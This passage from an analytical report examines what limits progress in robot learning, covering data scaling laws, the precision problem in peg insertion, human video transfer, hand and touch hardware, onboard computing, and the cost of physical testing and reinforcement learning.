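- *L*∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for example because people do the same task in different ways.
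- *D*c is a constant, equal to the amount of data at which the second term would be 1.
- α is the exponent, which sets how fast the error falls.

Doubling the data divides the second term by 2^α. If α were 0.2, each doubling would reduce that term by 13%, and halving it would take 32 times as much data. Each further improvement takes more data than the last, so collecting enough may be expensive even if the law is reliable.

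Generalist AI uses this formula without *L*∞. It trained copies of GEN-0 on subsets of its data, fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and measured how well they predicted the next movement in unseen recordings. More data reduced the error on all 16 sets. A version of the model with one billion parameters soon stopped learning from additional data, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving.

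Generalist AI says that comparisons of eight pretraining datasets showed that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. However, the best and worst datasets differed by less than 5% in prediction error on dexterous tasks. That difference could be important or trivial, because prediction error doesn't directly measure how often a robot will complete a task.

### Predicting movements and completing tasks

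A robot policy might lift a cup by the handle when the recording shows a person lifting it by the rim. The policy's prediction is badly wrong, but the cup still gets to the sink. Another policy might match a recording almost perfectly but miss a cable socket by two millimetres. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the error in predicted movements did not reliably track task success, so it measured success instead.

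Four large studies have varied the amount of training data, but they measured different things.

| Model | Training data varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Subsets of 270,000 hours of manipulation | Mainly error in predicting the next movement | Error fell according to a fitted power law |
| LingBot-VLA | 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation | Success and progress on 25 real tasks | Both rose, with no published formula |
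| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | About 2,500 to 20,000 hours from handheld grippers | Prediction error, and success on four real tasks in new places | Error fell, and success rose from 53% to 75% |
| Open-HumanWAM | 100 to 50,000 hours of human video | Success on 50 simulated tasks | Success rose by a roughly fixed amount for each tenfold increase |

GEN-0 also did better on real robots with more pretraining, in blind comparisons that Generalist AI ran after fine-tuning with only 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data. But the formula is for prediction error and can't be used to predict when a robot will reach 99% success.

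A robot model's success rate can rise steadily with more data and still be far too low for the model to be useful. Wu and colleagues measured LingBot-VLA's success rate directly and saw no sign of the improvement levelling off by 20,000 hours of data. But after fine-tuning on 130 recordings of each task, the finished model succeeded in only 16.9% of trials on the full 100-task benchmark, compared with 13.0% for π0.5. On average, it completed 35% of a task before failing or running out of time.

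*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* connects the two kinds of measurement. Xiaomi trained a model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a 20,000-hour set of gripper recordings, then gave each version the same further training on robot data. It tested them on real robots, which tidied shoes and sofas, packed bags and organised tables in places that were new to the model, though the training data included these chores. Without any gripper recordings, the robots succeeded 26% of the time. Training on an eighth of the recordings, about 2,500 hours, raised this to 53%, half raised it to 69%, and all of them to 75%. Prediction error also fell with more data. Xiaomi used its full collection of over 100,000 hours for the finished model, but limited the scaling tests to 20,000 hours because of the computing cost.

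The amount of data needed for a 95% success rate depends heavily on the formula used to extrapolate these results. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, success rose by about seven percentage points per doubling of the data. If that continued, it would reach 95% at about 130,000 hours. But the failure rate may instead follow a power law. It fell from 47% to 25% over the same eightfold increase in data, and at that rate it would take about four million hours to reach 5%. There are too few tests to tell which estimate is closer, but the smaller one is probably too optimistic, because success can't exceed 100% and so the gains per doubling must eventually shrink.

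### What 50,000 hours of human video bought

Ma and colleagues fitted a law for success itself:

*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *H*

*S* is the percentage of trials in which the robot succeeds, *H* is the number of hours of human video, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in video raises the success rate by *b* percentage points. After pretraining on video, every model was fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task, all recorded in plain scenes.

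With their basic design, *b* was 4.4 in the familiar scenes, 15.9 with new backgrounds, and 10.2 when the lighting, clutter and table height changed as well. They then tested a design that predicts future images before choosing its movements. In familiar scenes, it succeeded 87% to 89% of the time whether it was trained on 100 hours of video or 50,000. With new backgrounds, the extra video raised success from 49.1% to 73.2%, and with everything randomised, from 21.5% to 42.9%. The extra video mostly helped the robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings, much as pretraining did in Toyota Research Institute's experiments.

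The same held on real robots. The team fine-tuned models with and without the human video on tasks such as stacking paper cups and folding towels. In familiar conditions, the video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5%. With a different tablecloth or lighting, the model without the video succeeded once in 40 attempts, while the model with it succeeded 27 times.

Training on video also reduced the need for robot data. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of video and five robot demonstrations per task outperformed one trained on 50 demonstrations per task and no video. This would save a lot of teleoperation for a company that wants to add tasks quickly.

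The variety of the video mattered as well as its length. Ma and colleagues built two series of datasets, each growing from 100 hours to the same 5,000-hour collection. The 100-hour set covered 62 tasks in one series and 2,288 in the other. Success rose more steeply in the series that began with fewer tasks. Since both series ended with the same data, this is probably because the less varied 100 hours taught the model less.

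A scaling law like this one describes a single method, so it can greatly exaggerate how much data the next method will need. From 100 to 50,000 hours of video, the better design's success rate in fully randomised scenes rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take some 43 billion hours, or about five million years, which is 50 times Goldberg's figure. But the team improved much faster by changing the method. Its finished model used the same 50,000 hours, plus a smaller set of video from cameras on people's wrists and longer fine-tuning, and it succeeded in 68.9% of trials in randomised scenes. According to the fitted trend, the same gain would have taken more than a thousand times as much video. A model that also learned from robot data and pictures of the goal reached 84.6%.

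### From human hands to robot grippers

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports that models could apply what they learned from human video to robots only after enough robot pretraining. The company added human video while fine-tuning models that had different amounts of this pretraining. Models pretrained on few places, tasks and robot bodies gained little from the video. With sufficiently varied pretraining, the video nearly doubled performance in situations that only the human recordings had covered. The company attributes this to varied pretraining leading a model to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways when they do the same thing.

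If so, robot data and human video are partly complements, and a developer with little robot data may wrongly conclude that human video doesn't work. It would also mean that data useless to one generation of models could be valuable to the next, which is one way robotics could improve suddenly.

Hour for hour, human video may even be better than robot recordings for pretraining. Ma and colleagues pretrained models on equal amounts of one or the other, then fine-tuned them in the same way on robot demonstrations. At 100 hours, robot recordings were slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. At 5,000 hours, human video led by 52.3% to 45.6% with new backgrounds, and 1,000 hours of it outperformed 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The human video also covered a wide range of tasks and scenes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from that variety. The results also don't show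 that robots can do without robot data, because every model was fine-tuned on some. Pertsch told Davison that human data "is not a silver bullet" and that fine control will still take a large amount of robot data.

The most systematic comparison of data mixtures is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a paper from Toyota Research Institute for the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies using about 4,000 hours of manipulation data and 50 million image-text examples. They started with 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot, added other kinds of data separately and in combination, and tested the policies in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones.

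The following additions helped robots deal with new tasks, changed surroundings or unfamiliar instructions:

- ordinary image-and-text data, such as questions about where objects are;
- written descriptions of what the robot does in its recordings;
- written descriptions of human videos;
- recordings from other types of robot.

None of them made a statistically significant difference on familiar tasks under familiar conditions. Combining them worked best, and the resulting policy succeeded in 72.6% of simulated trials on new tasks. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations each of three long jobs, such as pouring ingredients into soup, it completed 90.2% of the work on average. (That figure gives credit for partly finished jobs, so the success rate would be lower.)

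Extra training on robot movements converted into tokens brought no significant benefit. Lin and colleagues also had a model infer a code for the movement between successive frames of human video. Training on these codes helped when there was little data from the target robot, but the benefit faded as that data increased.

This seems to contradict the large gains that Ma and colleagues got from human movement. However, they used tracked hand positions converted into the same form as robot movements, whereas the codes had no fixed physical meaning. Lin and colleagues also had far less human video (2,271 hours) and suggest that detailed hand tracking could work better. The value of human video therefore depends on how much information about movement a developer can extract from it and how much varied robot data the model already has.

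### The curse of precision

All these results measure success with new tasks and surroundings, but factory owners often need a robot to do one unchanging task very accurately. Xu and colleagues studied this kind of precision in simulation. In their main task, a robot arm put a square peg into a square hole, with the clearance varied from 10 mm down to 4 mm. They trained policies from scratch on different numbers of demonstrations and counted how often each succeeded.

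For a fixed clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent shrank as the fit got tighter. Halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with 10 mm of clearance and about 38 times as many with 4 mm.

They then fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

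*N* is the number of demonstrations and *P* is the clearance in millimetres, so a smaller *P* means a harder task. *c* is the tightest clearance that the whole system could approach with unlimited data. *m* and *n* are fitted constants, and *m* is larger for higher success rates. For the peg, *c* was 2.35 mm at every success rate. (Xu and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their fitted values are consistent with each other only if it is 2.)

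Halving the clearance from *P* to *P*/2 therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations by

2^(*m* [1/(*P*/2 − *c*) − 1/(*P* − *c*)])

For the change from 10 mm to 5 mm at a 50% success rate, *m* is 8.59 and the term in square brackets is 1/2.65 − 1/7.65, or about 0.247. Their product is about 2.12, so the increase is a factor of 2^2.12, or about 4.3. The same calculation gives much larger increases for higher success rates.

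| Success rate | Demonstrations at 10 mm | Demonstrations at 5 mm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 430 | 1,900 | 4.3 times |
| 70% | 730 | 9,400 | 13 times |
| 90% | 2,300 | 305,000 | 133 times |

The last row is a rough estimate, because Xu and colleagues give examples of datasets with only up to 2,000 demonstrations, and 305,000 is a long extrapolation. Even so, greater precision and greater reliability clearly each require more demonstrations, and the increases multiply when a task requires both. Halving the clearance again, to 2.5 mm, would bring the task so close to the limit that even 50% success would take about 10^16 times as many demonstrations, so in practice more data of the same kind would never be enough.

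But the limit, *c*, depends on the robot's cameras, the demonstrations and how much the objects vary. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, *c* rose from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. Changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original script paused at the hole to make small corrections, so very similar images were paired with different movements, which made the demonstrations harder to learn from. The new script pushed the peg straight in. It succeeded only about half the time at 5 mm, compared with about 98% for the original, but the team kept only the successes, and these trained a better policy. When the objects varied only in position, not in size or orientation, *c* fell to 1.00 mm, which should help factories that can control their surroundings.

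The law has been tested only narrowly. Each combination of clearance and dataset size had a single training run, and the policies had no pretraining and only imitated demonstrations. The law might not hold for robots that practise and learn from the results, or for robot foundation models. In the fine-tuning tests by Lin and colleagues, policies with less varied pretraining mostly failed because they were imprecise, for example misaligning a bottle cap, while the policy pretrained on the full mixture handled such steps well. This suggests that broad data can improve precision to some extent, but nobody has measured whether it changes *c*.

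Engineers can also avoid the problem by using conventional control methods for the part of a task that requires precision. These methods achieve high precision from equations and careful measurement, without demonstrations. For example, a robot could use a learned policy to bring a plug near its socket and a conventional controller to insert it. This works best when the parts are known in advance, so it helps more on a production line than in a kitchen.

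### Which part of the limit is going away

The shortage of varied, everyday data is easing quickly. People can now record it without a robot, software can label it, and collections have grown from tens of hours to around a million hours in a few years. More of this data has repeatedly improved success in new surroundings, both on real robots and in simulation, and reduced the number of demonstrations needed for each task. Success rates are still low on the hardest tests, but none of the four studies found a point where more varied data stopped helping a sufficiently large model.

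Robots still need some data from their own bodies, though the amount needed for each task is falling. Even a small amount is an obstacle for household robots, because few owners will make recordings for every new appliance.

Researchers have made much less progress on collecting data about contact. Handheld grippers and head cameras record where things move but little about how hard they press, and datasets with force readings, such as RH20T, are small by comparison. More demonstrations also may not make robots precise. If the law found by Xu and colleagues holds on real machines, a better wrist camera or cleaner demonstrations could help more than collecting a hundred times as much data.

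Generalist AI's claim that data no longer limit robotics therefore seems premature, but Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years overstates the problem for many chores. A robot that tidies a living room can be several millimetres off and try again, so it should benefit from almost any varied data. A robot that connects cables inside a PC has to be accurate in a cramped space, and a million more hours of data from people tidying living rooms would probably help it little.

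## Do hands, sensors and batteries hold robots back more than software?

A robot may also fail because of its hardware, such as a weak finger, which more training data won't fix. One way to check is to have a person control the robot by teleoperation. If the person can do the task, the arms, grippers and motors are adequate for it, and the robot mainly needs a better policy. Russ Tedrake bases his high opinion of today's hardware on this test.

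Success is more informative than failure in this test, because bad controls alone can make an operator fail or work slowly. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), handing over a cup took an average of 60 seconds with the team's controls and 77 to 98 seconds with three other kinds. Even with the team's controls, picking up a pen took 31 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the human baseline, apparently a person working by hand.

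The test also leaves out several things that matter to a buyer. An operator plugging in one cable doesn't show that the robot's fingers will survive a year of that work, or that the robot costs less than a worker. An operator in the same room can see the scene directly, so success there doesn't show that the robot's cameras are good enough. People also have a lifetime of experience in judging weight and grip by eye, so a task they can do without touch may still require touch sensors when a policy controls the robot.

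### A person and four policies on the same arm

The most useful comparison of teleoperated and autonomous work comes from Positronic Robotics, which makes software for running and testing robots. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes the company's benchmark, in which an arm with a two-jawed gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Positronic fine-tuned four publicly available models on the same roughly 13 hours of recordings of this task. The person running the tests didn't know which model was in control.

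The launch post for PhAIL also gives the speed of a person doing the job by hand.

| In control | Items per hour | Share of items moved |
|---|---|---|
| Person using bare hands | 1,331 | 100% |
| Person teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% |

The operator moved every item, so the arm and gripper can do the whole job. The teleoperated robot worked at a quarter of the rate of bare hands, and the best policy worked at about a fifth of the teleoperated rate. A policy as good as the operator would make this robot about five times as productive, but still only a quarter as fast as a person's hands. Some of that fourfold loss comes from the teleoperation controls rather than the robot, but the figures don't show how much.

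Arkhangelskiy's later analysis puts more of the gap down to the policies, because it penalises failures more heavily. It uses the average time per item up to a limit:

*R* = ∫₀^τ (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*

*F*(*t*) is the share of items that the robot has placed within *t* seconds, and τ is the limit of 240 seconds. An item that the robot drops out of reach counts as 240 seconds. For example, a robot that placed half its items in 20 seconds each and lost the rest would score 130 seconds. The operator scored 10.5 seconds and the two best models about 77, roughly seven times as long.

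These results cover one arm and one simple job. Positronic used each model's standard training recipe, and the models' developers could probably have gotten better results. But Positronic had no model of its own in the comparison, and the results are consistent with Tedrake's view that the policy is the larger problem.

The gap between human operator and learned policy varies greatly by task. In *Teleopit* (2026), a person teleoperating a humanoid put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 attempts, and a policy trained on recordings of those attempts succeeded in 19 of 20. In *SAPS* (2026), the policy π0.5 succeeded in 50% of attempts at moving a marker, 25% at closing a drawer and 5% at opening a cabinet. When a person in the same room corrected its movements, average success on the same robot rose to between 93% and 98%, depending on how the system combined the person's commands with the policy's.

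Learned policies can also outperform human operators. *RL-100* (2025) describes a robot that learned first from people and then by practising. The robot completed 20 trials of a block-pushing task in the time an expert teleoperator took to complete 17 and a novice 13. A robot's performance under teleoperation is therefore a lower bound on what its hardware can do, and the true limit may be much higher.

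### The case that hardware is good enough

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck. His argument is that a future AI system able to do any job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot.

Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they could not see or reason, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, which was expensive. The alternative was to have a person operate the machine. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. He concludes that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work.

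He also thinks robots can do without humanlike hands. Some amputees farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Robots may not need to hold tools either, because engineers can mount a drill or screwdriver directly on an arm. Warehouses already use suction grippers, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks says developed together with soft packaging for home deliveries. Suction is now the quickest way to pick up such packages.

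The teleoperation results support Binder's view that robots could do the work, but they are weaker evidence that it would pay. He acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours. Redesigning tools also helps more in a factory than in a home, where jars and zips are made for fingers.

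The prosthesis is imperfect evidence. Its wearer can't feel with the hook, but can still sense load through the arm's muscles and tendons, and often has a second hand. The wearer also has a human brain. Hardware that is good enough for an AI system with human-level judgement may not be good enough for today's robot policies. A better sensor could make a task much easier for them to learn.

### The case that dexterity needs touch

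In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that dexterity depends on touch and that training on video leaves touch out. His earlier companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

Part of his evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. A video of the hand doesn't record what these receptors detect, including the tiny vibrations that some of them pick up when an object starts to slip.

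Brooks also argues that machine learning worked so well for speech recognition, image labelling and language because engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems divide sound into short frames and frequency bands, a technique from telephone engineering. Image models keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Language models break text into tokens. In each case, people had already worked out how to record and transmit the signal so that someone elsewhere could understand it. They have never done this for touch, so nobody knows what touch data a learning system should receive.

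He adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing. Most policies react to the latest sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Designs that pair a slow planner with a fast controller work partly this way.

Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Humanoids have since loaded parts in several factories, but those at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng have apparently worked so few hours that their use probably doesn't disprove his forecast.

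### Replies to Brooks, and robots with touch

The match experiment can also support the opposite conclusion, because the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, only more slowly. A household could accept a robot that took four times as long. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and she had learned to handle matches with full sensation, while a robot without touch has to learn without it.

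Robots have also done precise tasks that seemed to require touch. Brooks quoted Benjie Holson's estimate that robots trained by demonstration were accurate only to within 1 to 3 cm. By that December, a Physical Intelligence robot had put a key in a lock and turned it, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Rivière and Denain cite a Skild AI robot that put earphones in their charging case and realigned them when needed, although magnets in the case probably helped. They also cite a ByteDance robot that threaded laces through eyelets with 83% success, at about a fifth of human speed.

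These results show that robots can do precise work from vision alone, but not that they can achieve general dexterity without touch. The key-turning robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. A person can feel whether the key is going in, even with an unfamiliar lock.

Adding touch seems to improve results. *Vision-Language-Action Models — See, Speak, Act* (2026), a chapter in an online survey of robot hands and touch sensors, describes ForceVLA, a model that adds force readings to a design based on π0. Its success rate was 23.2 percentage points higher than that of a version without force readings, and it succeeded 90% of the time when something blocked the camera's view. This supports Brooks on the value of touch and suggests that developers can add touch to existing models without starting again.

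Touch sensors typically supply 100 to 1,000 readings a second, compared with about 30 images a second from cameras, and a large model can't respond to a slip within milliseconds. The survey recommends a separate fast controller that tightens the grip and sends the large model only a short summary, such as whether the object has slipped.

Researchers are also starting to collect touch data from people. *TouchBridge* (2026) describes a method that uses touch to help convert recordings of human hands into robot demonstrations. Policies that learned from 60 converted demonstrations per task succeeded in 72.5% of trials across four tasks, compared with 77.5% for policies that learned from 60 teleoperated ones. The human recordings were also much faster to collect than the teleoperated demonstrations. This weakens the claim that nobody can record touch in a form that robots can use, although the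 comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of touch.

### Hands, motors and batteries in 2026

Most robots still grip with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Agile Robots announced the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid due in early 2027. According to the companies' specifications, reported by NDTV Profit (2026), its five-fingered hands have 20 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) and a sense of touch. The article gives no figure for how long the fingers last.

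Such hands can do skilled work, at least when a person controls them. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) claims that its system lets an operator match human dexterity at moving objects within the hand, in tasks such as installing a light bulb. Policies trained on only 50 demonstrations per task had some success at three simplified tasks. If the claim holds up, durability and control are now bigger problems for robot hands than range of movement.

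Motors are a limit mainly for robots that have to carry their own weight. The Agile ONE SN weighs 40 kg and can lift 3 kg with each arm, so a large pot of water would be too heavy for one hand. Machines that stay in one place or move on a heavy base, such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch, don't have this problem.

Batteries also matter mostly to robots that move around. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the robot draws a few hundred watts in normal motion and one or two kilowatts at its peak, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The battery would last five hours at 400 watts and two hours at a steady kilowatt. Wheeled robots can run for 10 to 20 hours, Rivière and Denain report, but they struggle on slopes and rough ground. Short battery life adds cost, because the owner needs spare batteries or more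 robots to cover a shift, but it doesn't explain why plugged-in robots drop things.

### How much computing a robot can carry

A chatbot developer can train a large model first and then find enough chips to run it. Chiam and colleagues explain that robot developers have to start with the hardware, because the model must respond in time on a computer that the robot can carry and its buyer can afford. Most leading robot models therefore have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions.

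NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, the best computer made for robots, draws 40 to 130 watts and has about a tenth of the computing power of one of the company's B200 data-centre chips. The world-action model DreamZero needed two data-centre chips, with roughly twenty times the computing power of a Thor, to plan about seven times a second. On a Thor, each plan would take nearly three seconds. A plan covers only 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would stand still almost half the time.

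The larger chips are impractical for the robot to carry. Each needs liquid cooling and draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, so two would drain a humanoid's battery in about 45 minutes even if the robot never moved.

Some developers instead run the model on a computer away from the robot. Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on a single data-centre chip, while Figure runs Helix entirely on board. Chiam and colleagues expect many robots to split the work between onboard and remote computers. A large planner that updates a few times a second can tolerate a network delay, but the controller that adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second has to stay on the robot.

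Chiam and colleagues found that one data-centre chip, NVIDIA's newer B300, could also run DreamZero for seven robots in turn. 99% of the responses arrived within 1.16 seconds, before the robot had finished the previous 1.6 seconds of movement. The researchers assumed a network delay of only 10 milliseconds and didn't check whether their faster settings made the robots worse at their tasks.

Computing is therefore a fairly weak limit for a factory arm, which can be wired to a nearby server. It is a stronger limit for a robot moving around a house with patchy Wi-Fi, because the robot needs enough onboard computing to stop or continue safely when the connection fails.

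### Why a better model doesn't reach every robot at once

When a company improves a chatbot, every user can have the new version the same day, because a phone or laptop only has to display the answer. A robot model's output has to move a particular body. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, define the embodiment gap as the gap between a model, representation or dataset that robots can share and its use on one particular robot. Closing it can require several kinds of work on each new type of robot:

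- connecting the model's plans to skills that the robot has;
- aligning cameras, coordinates and command rates, so that an instruction to move forward slightly produces the intended distance and speed;
- adjusting grip and force, since a hand with a different number of fingers has to lift the same cup in a different way;
- making sure that the robot stops safely and can recover after a failure.

Touch recordings from different robots are difficult to pool because the sensors sit in different places and measure pressure differently. The same reading can mean firm contact on one robot and light contact on another. This is a practical example of Brooks's complaint that touch has no common format.

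Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work each left to be done on a new robot. None fell under safety and recovery, which they take as a sign of neglect rather than success. They also checked how nine groups of methods reported their results, and for seven they found no count of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries. A high success rate on a new robot may therefore depend partly on engineers who spent weeks adjusting the robot.

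The gap seems to have narrowed for similar machines, since π0.7 folded shirts on unfamiliar arms. Standard designs could narrow it further. NVIDIA says the Agile ONE SN, which it offers as a ready-made platform for developers, cuts setup from several weeks to a few days. A company with thousands of identical robots could send them all a new policy overnight, much as companies update chatbots.

That wouldn't help most existing robots. Many scripted industrial robots would need cameras, a faster computer and new safety checks before a general model could control them.

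## How much does testing in the physical world slow progress?

A robotics team with good data and capable hardware still has to test whether each new version of its policy works. A software company can run thousands of automatic tests on a new program within minutes, because extra copies of a program cost almost nothing. A robot learning to pick up cups has to make each test attempt in real time, and somebody has to put the cup back before the next one.

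### One cycle of robot research

Suppose a team wants its robot to stop dropping cups on the way to the sink. The team changes something, perhaps the training data, and trains a new policy. The robot then attempts the task many times, and a person or a machine returns the cup to its starting place after each attempt. The team counts the failures, watches the recordings to see what went wrong, repairs any broken parts and decides what to change next.

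Faster chips can shorten training, and software can write code and review recordings, but the robot's attempts, resets and repairs still have to happen physically. A robot can learn to move faster, but coffee still takes time to pour. Durability tests are the slowest. To find out whether a robot finger survives a year of normal work, engineers have to run it for a year or wear it out sooner by a harsher method, which may not damage it in the same way.

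A change to a policy can also break a skill that used to work, because all of the policy's skills share the same weights. A team that has fixed the dropped cups may find that the robot now folds towels badly. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the term "retraining tax" for the work of collecting new data, retraining the policy and rechecking every old skill.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

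As with independent steps in a task, a robot that succeeds with probability *r* on each trial has a chance of *r*ⁿ of succeeding *n* times in a row. To claim with 95% confidence that a robot is at least that reliable, a team needs a run of successes so long that a robot with a success rate of exactly *r* would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

*r*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*

The table assumes that each trial takes two minutes, including the reset.

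| Reliability claimed | Trials needed with no failures | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1 |
| 99% | about 300 | 10 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | 100 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | 1,000 |

Verifying that a robot succeeds 99% of the time takes 300 trials if none fail and about 470 if one does. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as long to verify. The result applies only to the objects and places in the test.

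Researchers more often want to know which of two versions is better, which is much harder to tell as robots improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 90 trials of each version, or six robot-hours in total. Detecting a rise from 98% to 99% takes about 2,300 trials of each, or 150 robot-hours in total. The second improvement halves the number of failures, which could decide whether a factory buys the robot.

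General-purpose robots need more testing. Checking 99% reliability on 100 tasks would take about 1,000 robot-hours for every new version. In practice, teams test most tasks far less. Toyota Research Institute's careful comparison used 50 attempts per task, which would support a claim of only 94% reliability even if every attempt succeeded.

### More robots shorten the wait but not the bill

A company with 100 robots could run 3,000 two-minute trials in an hour, instead of the 100 hours one robot would take. It would still pay for 100 robot-hours of wear and supervision, and it would have to buy the robots. If people do the resets, it would also need enough people to keep all 100 robots busy.

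Trials of a finished policy are easy to divide among robots because no trial depends on another, but research is harder to divide because each round's results determine what to try next. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with up to eight identical two-armed robots at NVIDIA and two American universities. Each robot had its own AI coding agent, which ran the experiments and shared its code with the other agents.

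With one robot, the agents took roughly five hours to find a policy that could push a T-shaped block into position. With eight robots, they took two hours but used 16 robot-hours instead of roughly 5. For inserting pins into 4 mm holes, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, and the robot-hours again roughly tripled. The agents in the larger group spent more of their time reading each other's work, and the robots were idle more often.

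### Learning from practice on real robots

Trials slow progress less if the robot also learns from them, through reinforcement learning. QT-Opt, an early system, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Robots that start from a pretrained model now need far fewer attempts.

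*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a model of that name through practice. A robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert taking over to correct it, and a person records whether the attempt succeeded. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Movements that reduce the predicted number enough get a positive label in the training data, and the rest get a negative one. The model trains on all the attempts, including the failures, and afterwards the team always prompts it for positive movements.

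| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts | Over 90% success, with 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, with twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts | 97% success |

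If practice had the same time limits as the tests, the two rounds took at most 33 robot-hours for the T-shirts and shorts and 320 for the boxes, not counting resets. On two harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. These are the company's own results. People still had to label the outcomes, reset the scenes and make the corrections.

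In March 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* described a faster method, which leaves the large model unchanged and trains two small networks beside it. Both networks receive a compressed summary of the scene from the large model. One adjusts the movements that the large model proposes, and the other estimates how well those movements will turn out. The networks are small enough to learn during practice, with hundreds of updates per second.

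The company used this method only on the most delicate stage of each task. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, the method needed 15 minutes of robot data, after which half of the robot's attempts were faster than any of the teleoperated demonstrations. Across four tasks, it made the hardest stage up to three times faster. On one of them, driving a tiny screw, it raised success from 20% to 65% (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026, *RL Token*).

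Practice therefore offers a way around the curse of precision, the need for enormous numbers of demonstrations when tolerances are tight. The screw had to line up with the screwdriver to within a millimetre. But 65% is still too low for a factory, and each policy learned only one stage of one task.

The 15 minutes of data took two hours to collect because resets and other overhead took 105 minutes. In this case, an infinitely fast robot would have shortened the training by only an eighth, while eliminating the overhead would have made it eight times faster.

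### Why simulation worked better for walking

A simulator can avoid most of these delays. Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier system that ran thousands of simulated attempts per minute. At that rate, 3,000 trials take a few minutes at most, and the simulator resets itself.

Walking suits simulation because it depends mostly on the robot's own body, and the designers know the mass of each part and the strength of each motor. The feet touch the ground at a few places, and the ground is usually firm. Engineers don't know exactly how slippery a real floor will be, but they can train the policy in simulation with randomly varied friction until it copes with the whole range. If a foot lands slightly off target, the robot can correct its balance with the next step.

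Handling objects depends much more on things the engineers didn't design. A robot pushing a plug into a socket touches it at several points, and a small change in friction or angle can decide whether the plug slides in or jams. Random variation helps less because the right movement for a stiff cable may be wrong for a soft one, and the robot may not be able to tell which it has until it touches the cable.

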